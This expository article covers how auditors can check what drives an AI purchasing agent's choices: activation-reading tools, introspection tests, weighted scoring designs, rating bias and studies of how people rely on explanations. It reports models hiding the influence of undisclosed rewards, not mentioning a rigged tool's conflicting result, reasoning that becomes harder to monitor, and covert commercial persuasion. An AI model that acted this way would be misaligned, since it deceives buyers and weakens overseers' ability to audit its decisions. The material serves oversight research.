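Graphs take skill and time to read, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. The training examples include cases where researchers know the answer, for instance because they wrote the other model's instructions. An auditor could ask a model trained this way, "Is the model favouring the first offer?"

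The oracle can use that question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by about 10%. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models trained to keep a word secret, and found that oracles trained further on such a model's activations can become unable to detect the concept they are supposed to reveal.

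A natural language autoencoder works without a question. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation (the full list of numbers for one token at one layer) and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions. They measured success as:

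score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0. Scores were typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training, and the reward training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good score shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that every sentence in it is true. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the score barely fell, so the wording probably did not contain a hidden code. They also edited descriptions, had the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". Changing the description's rabbit references to mouse references made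 it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time.

Two of their cases resemble problems with a purchasing agent. In one, hidden instructions rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the descriptions of its internal activity. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions made odd answers more common. The behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. An operator's undisclosed preference for existing suppliers could similarly influence a purchasing agent.

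In the other case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculation tool that returned 492 when the correct answer was 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Someone reading only the trace would see a tool result followed by an answer, and could easily assume that the answer came from the tool.

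### When the translation is false

The descriptions contain false statements at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that did not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. They could check these claims against the passage, but an auditor needs claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check that way.

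*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from summer 2026, gives a further reason for caution. It measured whether descriptions plausibly fitted the text the model was reading, not whether they were true, because the underlying calculation is unknown. Among tools that started with plausible descriptions, plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6% over training. By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training. The newer project claims only that its findings would cast doubt on the method if they hold at larger scale.

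The computation required is another obstacle. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token in the 14,000-token context of the supplier agent's final call would take 7 million. Describing only a sample of tokens can miss the important ones. In a test where the model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected an evaluation, reading descriptions of 50 random tokens per response revealed this suspicion less often than reading the response itself.

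### Whether models notice planted concepts

If a model could observe its own activations, an auditor might only need to ask it about them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked about dust and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added that pattern to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it said yes before writing the word and then named the concept.

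Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the planted concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without a planted concept, none of the released models reported one. Planting concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't produce more yes answers, so the planting wasn't simply making the model agreeable.

The failures are just as relevant to rationales. When the concept "ocean" was planted, a model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model gave responses that suggested awareness of the planted concept in 2 of 50 cases. A buyer would ask something closer to that question, because a buyer doesn't know which influence to warn the agent about.

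In a related experiment, researchers put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense. The model later called it an accident. When the researchers also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. A model can therefore use its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to write something, but it can also claim it intended an output that someone else chose.

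*Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the detection result in Qwen-32B, a model with downloadable weights, and found signs of it in two larger models. Training raises the success rate considerably. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a model to detect planted concepts 95.5% of the time and name them 71.2% of the time, with no false alarms. It also describes work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models detected that something was wrong but often made up what it was. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether even accurate detection is more than sensitivity to an irregularity. It also warns that fine-tuning may install a new skill instead of revealing an existing one, a concern that applies to models trained to report the weights behind their recommendations.

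For disclosure, the problem of whether an agent correctly names what influenced its choice matters more than the philosophical one. An agent that reports "something unusual affected my choice" gives the auditor a reason to investigate. But if it then attributes its choice to the warranty when the cause was the order of the list, the buyer is worse informed than before.

### What an auditor can use

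Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). Complete explanations of a model's mechanisms have proved difficult, but translating activations into text has already been useful. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which do this, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the resulting descriptions as hypotheses to confirm by other methods, and think the tools need too much compute to run on every token while a production model is training. Google DeepMind's team had also turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical work by December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda,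 Engels and colleagues, 2025).

This comparison is urgent partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

None of these experiments recovered the full set of criteria and weights behind a recommendation with several options. The preeclampsia case came closest, identifying one rival diagnosis and a rough order of influence. Such work doesn't justify putting "verified by interpretability" in an operator's decision record.

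An auditor who can reach a commercial model only through its provider's service can't use any of these methods, because they all require the model's activations. Testing a downloadable model instead would reveal little, since two models can make the same choice in different ways. The auditor has more options if the agent itself runs on a downloadable model. Neuronpedia (2026), a public site for interpretability tools, offers natural language autoencoders for some open models and links to code for training others. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released code and a demonstration for another tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. They describe this work as preliminary.

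For a commercial model, the auditor can ask the provider to run the analysis and report specific results, such as how often A wins after the provider suppresses a feature for list position. The auditor can't check the provider's choice of feature, but can often test the same idea without access to the model's internals. For example, if descriptions of several neighbouring tokens mention that A is first in the list, the auditor has good reason to reorder the list and see whether A still wins as often.

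## Building an agent whose stated weights decide

An operator can set the weights itself, ask the model only for evidence and ratings, and use ordinary code to apply the weights and choose an option. It then doesn't have to recover weights from the model's choices or activations, because the model never applies any. This works best for choices between comparable options, such as suppliers, and most of the remaining problems are in the ratings.

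### Dividing the work

In the supplier case, the design has four steps:

1. Before any offers arrive, the buyer chooses the criteria, defines the rating scales and sets the weights at 0.5 for price, 0.3 for reliability and 0.2 for warranty.
2. The agent collects the offers. For each supplier and criterion, it gives a rating and copies out the passage that supports it.
3. A short program multiplies the ratings by the weights, adds up the results and picks the highest total. The ordering system accepts an order only for that supplier.
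4. The program stores the weights, ratings, passages, totals and winner, along with the versions of the model, the instructions and the program itself.

When code calculates the totals, anyone can repeat the calculation from the record and get 7.3, 7.2 and 6.5. The stated weights then decide the choice, because the choice follows from the totals. This holds only if nobody can quietly substitute another supplier afterwards, so the record needs a separate field for overrides. Putting the weights in the agent's instructions would not ensure that they decide the choice, because models follow such weights only partly.

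But the agent still decides that A's reliability deserves a 9, and someone chose these three criteria. A supplier that drops out before scoring gets no total.

Code can also calculate some of the ratings: the price rating from the price, and the reliability rating from the share of past orders that arrived on time. The model might then need to judge only the warranty terms.

### The margin and the break-even weight

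Suppose the buyer moves an amount of weight, d, from reliability to price. The totals become:

A = 6(0.5 + d) + 9(0.3 − d) + 8(0.2) = 7.3 − 3d

B = 9(0.5 + d) + 5(0.3 − d) + 6(0.2) = 7.2 + 4d

They are equal when 7d = 0.1, so B overtakes A once d exceeds about 0.014. B would win if price counted for 0.515 instead of 0.5, and no buyer knows the importance of price that precisely. Other shifts have their own break-even points:

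| Weight moves from | To | New winner | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Price | B | 0.014 |
| Warranty | Price | B | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Warranty | B | 0.050 |
| Price | Warranty | C | 0.267 |

A record that gives only the totals makes A look like the clear winner. If the record also gives the margin and the smallest shift that would change the winner, the reader can see that A and B nearly tied and that C was far behind.

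Ratings have break-even points too. A's lead of 0.1 disappears if its reliability rating falls by 0.1 / 0.3, or a third of a point. If ratings are whole numbers, a one-point change against A in any rating, its own or B's, would give B the contract. Suppose the agent rates A's reliability ten times and gives seven 9s and three 8s. The average is 8.7, which cuts A's total to 7.21 and its lead to 0.01. The record should keep all ten ratings. When the margin is smaller than the likely error, the program should report a tie and apply a tie-break that the buyer chose in advance, or pass the decision to a person.

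### Letting a model set the weights

A firm that finds weights hard to choose might ask a model for them. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), a model turns a user's description of their priorities into a scoring formula and refines it over several rounds. The formula's weights decide the score, but they may not be the ones the user would have chosen.

Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether such weights are reliable enough to use in running healthcare services in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*. Three agents played an intake worker, a care provider and a scheduler at an outpatient clinic. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. To get explicit weights, the researchers averaged repeated ratings and divided each average by the sum of the three.

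These weights responded sensibly to the situation. When the clinic's description showed longer waits, the agents rated waiting 0.5 to 0.7 points higher. In all 12 combinations of role and clinic condition, each role also gave its own concern more relative weight than the other roles did. But three rounds of discussion mostly erased these differences. After the agents exchanged scores and arguments, only one of the 12 clearly remained and three had reversed. Exchanging scores alone left three and reversed six. Moving every score towards the average preserved all 12, because this never changes the order of the scores. A firm that wants several viewpoints should therefore average the agents' separate answers rather than ask them to reach agreement.

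To estimate weights from choices, the researchers had agents compare ways of running an emergency department. Shorter waits required opening a minor injuries unit for more hours a week. They showed each pair of options in both orders, fitted a logistic regression that included the order, and tested it on pairs they had held back. With Qwen3.5-9B, the order alone predicted the choices about as well as the order and the outcomes together. In 30 checks where one option was better on both measures, this model picked the worse one six times. The larger Qwen3.5-27B passed all 30 checks, but it picked the same option in both orders for only 29% to 61% of the held-back pairs, depending on its role. Adding the outcomes clearly improved the predictions in two of the six combinations of model and role.

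Boresta and colleagues handled uncertain weights by finding each option's worst score across a range of weights, then choosing the option whose worst score was highest. Suppose the supplier's buyer is sure only that price should have a weight between 0.45 and 0.55, with reliability getting the rest. A's worst total is then 7.15 and B's is 7.0, so this rule picks A, even though B scores higher under some weights in the range.

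The rule and the average weights led to different choices in 10 of 16 outpatient comparisons and 5 of 6 emergency ones. In one emergency case, two estimates of the same weight, 0.645 and 0.662, fell on either side of the break-even point of 0.658, so they led to different plans. The plans differed by eight opening hours a week and about a minute of average waiting time.

Reporting a range does not make uninformative weights useful. For two roles with the smaller model, the range was 0 to 1, so the agents' choices revealed almost nothing about the trade-off. Boresta and colleagues used fairly small models and did not compare the weights with those of real patients or staff. A model can still draft the weights, but the person responsible for the decision should approve them before any offers arrive.

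### Arguments that a user can contest

Some considerations are awkward to fit into a fixed table because they apply only in certain cases. For example, a treatment may suit most patients but not those over 70. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) uses scored arguments instead. In its system, ArgEval, a language model reads clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments. For each treatment, it writes arguments for and against, gives each argument a strength from 0 to 1, and records which patients it applies to. When a patient arrives, the model extracts their details, and code removes the arguments that don't apply and calculates a score.

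In the simplest version, each treatment starts at 0.5. The code combines the supporting arguments, and separately the opposing ones, using this formula:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)...

If support is stronger than opposition, the score rises by the difference times the gap between the starting score and 1. If opposition is stronger, the score falls by the difference times the starting score. With a starting score of 0.5, one supporting argument of 0.6 and one opposing argument of 0.4, the final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

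A doctor who disagrees can change an argument's strength, add an argument or correct the patient's details. ArgEval uses the same arguments for every patient, so correcting them for one patient also affects recommendations for others. In a case study, ArgEval ranked surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. Dejl and colleagues adjusted the strengths of the arguments about the high dose and clarified two descriptions so that the model would infer that the tumour's location ruled out surgery. Across the whole test, these edits, based on a single patient, raised the share of recommendations matching the expected answer from 80.1% to 87.8%.

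A mistaken correction would spread just as widely, so an operator should rerun old cases before accepting a correction. The arguments explain the score faithfully because the code calculates the score from them alone. However, a model read the patient's file, wrote the arguments and chose their strengths, and it may have made mistakes at any of these steps.

### Logging refused proposals

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design for enforcing fixed rules. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is affordable alone, but together they exceed the budget, and each agent sees only its own part of the work. In this design, agents can only propose changes. A supervising component that sees everything works out the result of each proposal and checks it against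 a list of rules. It then approves the change, refuses it or refers it to a person. For each refusal or referral, it logs the proposal and the first rule the proposal would have broken.

Sterling proves two main results about this design. First, if the starting situation satisfies every rule, so does every later one, no matter what the agents propose or in what order. Second, each decision adds exactly one entry to the log, and no later step changes that entry. According to Sterling, a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and Sterling corrected errors in earlier versions.

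The proofs assume that the rules express the firm's real policy. If the firm mistakenly wrote the budget as $1,000,000, the component would enforce the wrong limit. The proofs also assume that other software records outside facts correctly and that the running program matches the mathematical description. Sterling recommends an extra layer of safeguards because real software has bugs. A human supervisor can also approve a change that breaks a rule, so when humans are involved, the first result holds only if all their decisions follow the rules.

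Logging only the first broken rule weakens disclosure. If an order from C breaks both the spending limit and the delivery deadline, the log shows only the one listed first. If that is the spending limit, C could cut its price, apply again and then be refused for late delivery. The component should check every rule and log each failure, which would take little extra computing.

This log, like a signed record of refusals, covers only what the agents proposed, so it can't show why A beat B. A purchasing system could use rules for firm limits and the weighted sum for the remaining trade-offs.

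### Ratings that favour a preferred answer

An agent that prefers A can no longer choose it directly, but it can still favour A by rating it generously on the criteria. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) shows how closely judgements on criteria can change with a verdict. People and AI models chose between literary texts, first with one set of authorship labels and then with another. When the labels changed which text an evaluator preferred, the evaluator's explanation also reversed its position on at least one criterion in about 96% of cases, compared with about 1% when the preference stayed the same. The labels might have changed the verdict first or the judgements on the criteria first, but in either case the criteria didn't stop the labels from influencing the decision.

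Supplier names could have a similar effect. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search for products, hotels and academic papers. They looked at pairs of results where the agent selected only one, and where one result met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse result came from a website the model favoured and the better one from a website it avoided, the median model picked the worse one 68% of the time. With the websites reversed, it did so 2% of the time. Hiding the websites' names weakened the preference.

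Names matter most when options are otherwise close. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. In head-to-head tests, an invented brand needed a customer rating less than a tenth of a star higher to win half the time. A name advantage that small could still decide between A and B.

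The agent should therefore rate one offer on one criterion at a time, with the supplier's name removed. It shouldn't see the weights or the other ratings, since it could use them to work out which rating would make A win. An auditor can then run four tests:

- Restore the names, then swap them between offers. The ratings should stay with the offers, not follow the names.
- Add an irrelevant endorsement. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), telling a model that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted its ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points.
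- Add an impressive claim without evidence. When Chu and Hou added invented clinical evidence or similar claims to an unknown brand's description, it beat the real brand in 73% of trials, up from about 4%. Hiding names doesn't prevent this.
- Give two suppliers the same warranty text. Their warranty ratings should match.

The last test also shows whether the agent is rating the offer or just the importance of the criterion. Freedman and Toni collected scores for how decisive each attribute was. In three of the models' settings, the scores were positive in 87% to 89% of cases where the options were tied on that attribute, even though a tied attribute could not have decided the choice.

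Rating offers separately makes it harder to apply the scale the same way to each. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed descriptions of the criteria made models' scores considerably more consistent. *From Weights to Words* (2026) instead has a model compare two options on one criterion, then repeat the comparison with the options in the opposite order. It keeps only the judgements that agree and calculates scores from the wins and losses. This takes more model calls, but it is a good check when two totals are close.

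Ratings can also distort the effect of the weights without favouring any supplier. Language models' scores tend to be skewed and bunched together, according to *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026). Suppose warranty has a weight of 0.2 and price has a weight of 0.5. If the agent rates every warranty 7 or 8, warranty can separate two suppliers by at most 0.2 points, while price ratings from 4 to 9 can separate them by 2.5. Warranty then has much less influence than its weight suggests. The record should show the spread of ratings on each criterion, and the buyer should define in advance what earns a 2 or a 9.

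### Criteria that count twice

Suppose the buyer adds punctuality as a fourth criterion, gives it the same weight as reliability and scales the four weights to add up to 1. If reliability already meant arriving on time, the agent will give each supplier the same rating for both, and reliability will in effect have a weight of 0.46. A's total becomes 7.7 and B's 6.7, so A's lead grows from 0.1 to 1.0 although nobody has learned anything new about the suppliers.

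Scored arguments have the same problem. In the earlier example, adding a reworded copy of the supporting argument raises the combined support from 0.6 to 0.84 and the treatment's score from 0.6 to 0.72. Strengthening the original argument from 0.6 to 0.7 would raise the score only to 0.65. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses a similar method, warns that adding or removing an argument can matter more than a modest change in its strength. A reviewer should look for duplicates before adjusting strengths.

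To find overlapping criteria, an auditor can check whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together across many suppliers, then remove one criterion and see whether the winner changes. But ratings may also move together because of a halo effect, where the model's overall impression influences every rating. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), GPT-4.1's overall scores for language learners correlated more strongly with human complexity scores (0.93) than its own complexity scores did (0.85).

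To separate the two causes, the auditor can invent an offer from a supplier that always delivers on time but whose parts often fail. If the buyer's definitions require the same rating for both criteria, the criteria overlap. If the definitions require different ratings but the agent gives similar ones, the agent is at fault. This test is safer than comparing an agent's halo score with a published figure, because such figures can change with the calibration. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that, for the same group of human raters, one halo measure ranged from 0 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

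### Considerations that resist scoring

Suppose a news report alleges that supplier A uses forced labour. An "ethics" criterion with a weight of 0.1 would let a low enough price outweigh the allegation. If the buyer would never accept forced labour, the agent should apply a rule that excludes any supplier that uses it, and log both the rule and the evidence. The agent should refer an unproven allegation to a person, because a rating of 4 would hide that nobody knows whether the allegation is true.

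A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. Suppose three suppliers have these ratings on two criteria:

| Supplier | Price | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 9 |
| R | 5.5 | 5.5 |

R's total is 5.5 whatever the weights, but P or Q always scores at least 6, so R can never win. Many buyers would still prefer R, since neither of its ratings is poor. Four of the 11 emergency department plans that Boresta and colleagues compared also could not win under any weights, although no other plan beat them on both measures. The worst-case rule in that study could select one of the four. A buyer who cares about balance could also set a minimum rating for each criterion.

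To find missing criteria, the firm can ask an experienced buyer to read some offers before seeing any totals and note anything important that the criteria don't cover. It should also review the override field. If buyers have overridden the program six times because a supplier was about to close a factory, financial stability should probably be a criterion.

### Whether the decisions get worse

Scoring each criterion separately doesn't have to reduce quality. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) had models grade search results on four criteria and then combined the grades. This method produced the best ranking of search systems in a 2024 competition, with a correlation of 0.99. But judging relevance is a narrower task than choosing a supplier, and the overall ranking can be good even when some individual results are graded wrongly.

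ArgEval's results were more mixed. Dejl and colleagues tested it on 360 invented brain tumour patients and nine treatments, using expected answers from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. They tried eight versions of the system with each of two models:

| Model | Match rate without arguments | Match rate with ArgEval |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.8% | 44.3% to 84.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 86.3% | 62.8% to 88.2% |

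The best version narrowly beat the unaided model in one case and did worse in the other. An operator would have to pick a version before knowing which was best, and a bad pick could give much worse results. The versions that let the model choose each treatment's starting score, instead of using 0.5, did particularly badly.

A firm can test its design by comparing the weighted program with an agent that chooses freely and with a program that uses equal weights. The test should use past purchases where the firm knows how the supplier performed, excluding any it used to set the weights. If the free agent does better, the cases that it got right and the weighted program got wrong may point to a missing criterion or a trade-off that a weighted sum can't express. If equal weights do just as well, the firm has little reason to defend weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a supplier that lost by a tenth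 of a point.

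## What disclosure does to readers and to models

A buyer can have accurate weights, a full list of rejected suppliers and a faithful rationale, and still be no better at spotting a bad recommendation. Advocates of disclosure usually assume that people who can see an agent's reasons will accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. Researchers test this assumption by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they accept wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject right advice (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, lists both among the objective measures. Asking people how much they trust the agent is no substitute, because an explanation that makes every recommendation sound better will raise both trust and over-reliance.

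### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran an influential early test of explained AI advice. In the studies they reviewed, such advice made people more accurate, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could catch some of the other's mistakes.

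Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission questions, with about 100 people in each condition. On the beer reviews, unassisted people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the screen also highlighted the words behind that answer, they were right 88% of the time, not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, nor did adding the argument for the AI's second-choice answer.

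A pilot with 50 people per condition suggests why. Explanations slightly improved people's performance when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, because people followed the AI more often in both cases. Highlighting words that favoured the other answer weakened this effect.

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, which might make the problem worse. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. The problems were hard enough that few participants could solve them. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people.

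| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the paper's table, the full chain of thought led people to accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and it produced the same overall accuracy as the arguments for and against. This doesn't support the abstract's conclusion that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The study is also small, with about 100 judgements behind each acceptance rate. The margin of error on the difference between two groups is therefore about 14 percentage points, so the fall from 54.2%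 to 46.9% could easily be chance. Even in the most accurate groups, people misjudged four answers in ten.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. The one-sided argument got the highest ratings for showing how the AI had reached its answer (83% of responses called it helpful), although a different model had written it afterwards. The actual chain of thought got the lowest, at 56.5%. When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and correctly judged 55.8% of them. When they found it unhelpful, they correctly judged 66.7%, mainly because most of those answers were wrong and people became suspicious. An operator that has a model tidy up the reasoning for customers may therefore remove a useful warning sign.

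In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated DeepSeek-R1's raw chains of thought as more demanding and frustrating to read than summaries or explanations of them.

One difficulty may be that readers can rarely check what they read. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites earlier findings that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people verify only when it takes little effort. A link to the clause in supplier A's warranty is much easier to check than a paragraph praising the warranty. Making the text easier to follow isn't enough. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which summarises several reader experiments, reports that highlighting parts of a chain of thought can help people recognise correct answers but can also make incorrect ones persuasive.

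Experienced readers may instead rely too little on correct advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on tutoring decisions. When both groups saw only the AI's answer, the tutors went wrong despite correct advice more often than the public did. When both groups also saw written reasoning, they did not differ significantly. Operators with specialist reviewers should therefore measure under-reliance too, and not assume that every rejection reflects good judgement.

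### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that the recommendation causes much of the trouble, because people fixate on it and stop considering other options. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then offers evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision tools to work like Prudence, but most work like Bluster.

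For the supplier choice, such a tool would not recommend A. A buyer leaning towards B could select it and see the evidence for it (its low price) and against it (its late deliveries), then do the same for A and C. Miller bases the design on research into expert decision-makers, who tend to narrow the options by intuition and then look for evidence for and against each one that remains. The tool is meant for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, such as choosing a main supplier, where a person is accountable and has time to explore.

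Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built and tested a version for house prices. Their system measures how strongly each feature of a house supports a price category:

weight of evidence = ln(P(feature | category) / P(feature | other categories))

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are in a good location, compared with 20% of other houses. A good location then adds ln(0.6 / 0.2) ≈ 1.1 to the score for "high". If 10% of high-priced houses are old, compared with 40% of the others, being old adds ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ −1.4, which is evidence against "high".

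In the trial, 302 people rated how likely it was that each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the likelihoods people stated and the truth. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most.

| Participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Brier score |
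|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.290 |
| The same evidence, recommendation hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.295 |
| Evidence for and against every price, recommendation hidden | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.267 |

Miller's design did best, and it took people no longer. Compared with the ordinary recommendation, it reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 points and agreement with right ones by 6.6 points.

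That trade looks good because the model was wrong so often. If the same rates applied to a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, the design would cause people to reject right advice more often than it saved them from wrong advice. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the design would help overall only if following wrong advice did at least six times as much harm as rejecting right advice. These figures are rough because people would probably behave differently with a better model, but they support Miller's restriction to decisions with serious consequences.

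Balanced evidence can also mislead. In a follow-up where people explained their choices, the evidence about one house was entirely in favour of "medium" and strongly against "high". Everyone who saw it chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

A second trial found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The group with Miller's design had one button for the evidence in favour and another for the evidence against. This group had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without any AI and 0.173 for people who saw only the AI's estimate. The differences between the five groups weren't significant, so the design may not have done harm.

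Only 62.6% of the participants who had buttons for opening the evidence used them in every round. The evidence was harder to avoid in Le and colleagues' trial, which may explain some of the difference. The model in the second trial was also only slightly better than the participants, so its evidence was less useful to them. Both trials used simple statistical models and members of the public, so Miller's proposal remains promising but unproven for a professional buyer with a language model. An operator that adopts it should show the evidence on the screen rather than behind a button.

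### A seller's agent

In these experiments, nobody gained if participants chose badly. A shop's agent, however, may have a reason to favor one product, and it writes both the recommendation and the reasons for it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

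The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
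| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without anyone noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced about 20%, so moving sponsored books to the front had little effect on these people, though position can strongly affect shopping agents. The difference came from what the model said. Without labels, only 22.3% of the people the model tried to persuade reported any bias, and 14.6% did when the model also tried to hide its intent.

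The labels and warning lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 12 points to a slight rise. More than half of the people who received a clear warning still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label identifies the product but doesn't show the reader which of the model's arguments are sales talk.

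The models praised sponsored books, but conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the model added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. This is a correlation, because the models picked their own tactics. In a list of rejected alternatives, a field headed "why this option was rejected" calls for the same kind of caveat. An agent could list every rival, give a true drawback of each, and steer the buyer while appearing unusually open.

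The record should therefore give each option the same fields, including drawbacks of the recommended one. An auditor can also compare how much the agent wrote about each option. In the persuasion condition, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

Because the sponsorship was random, the experiment doesn't show that people got worse books. Participants in every condition were about equally willing to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. After they learned about the promotion, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. The harm could be greater if a sponsor paid to promote something the buyer didn't need, or if the purchase were a loan.

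### Steering by the choice of question

An agent can also influence a choice before it compares any options. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) simulated a shopping assistant that asks the customer one question and passes the answer to a separate recommender, which has no information about which product is sponsored. A program with fixed preferences answered the questions in place of human shoppers.

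One of Li's examples has two pairs of headphones with these ratings:

| | First feature | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 6 |

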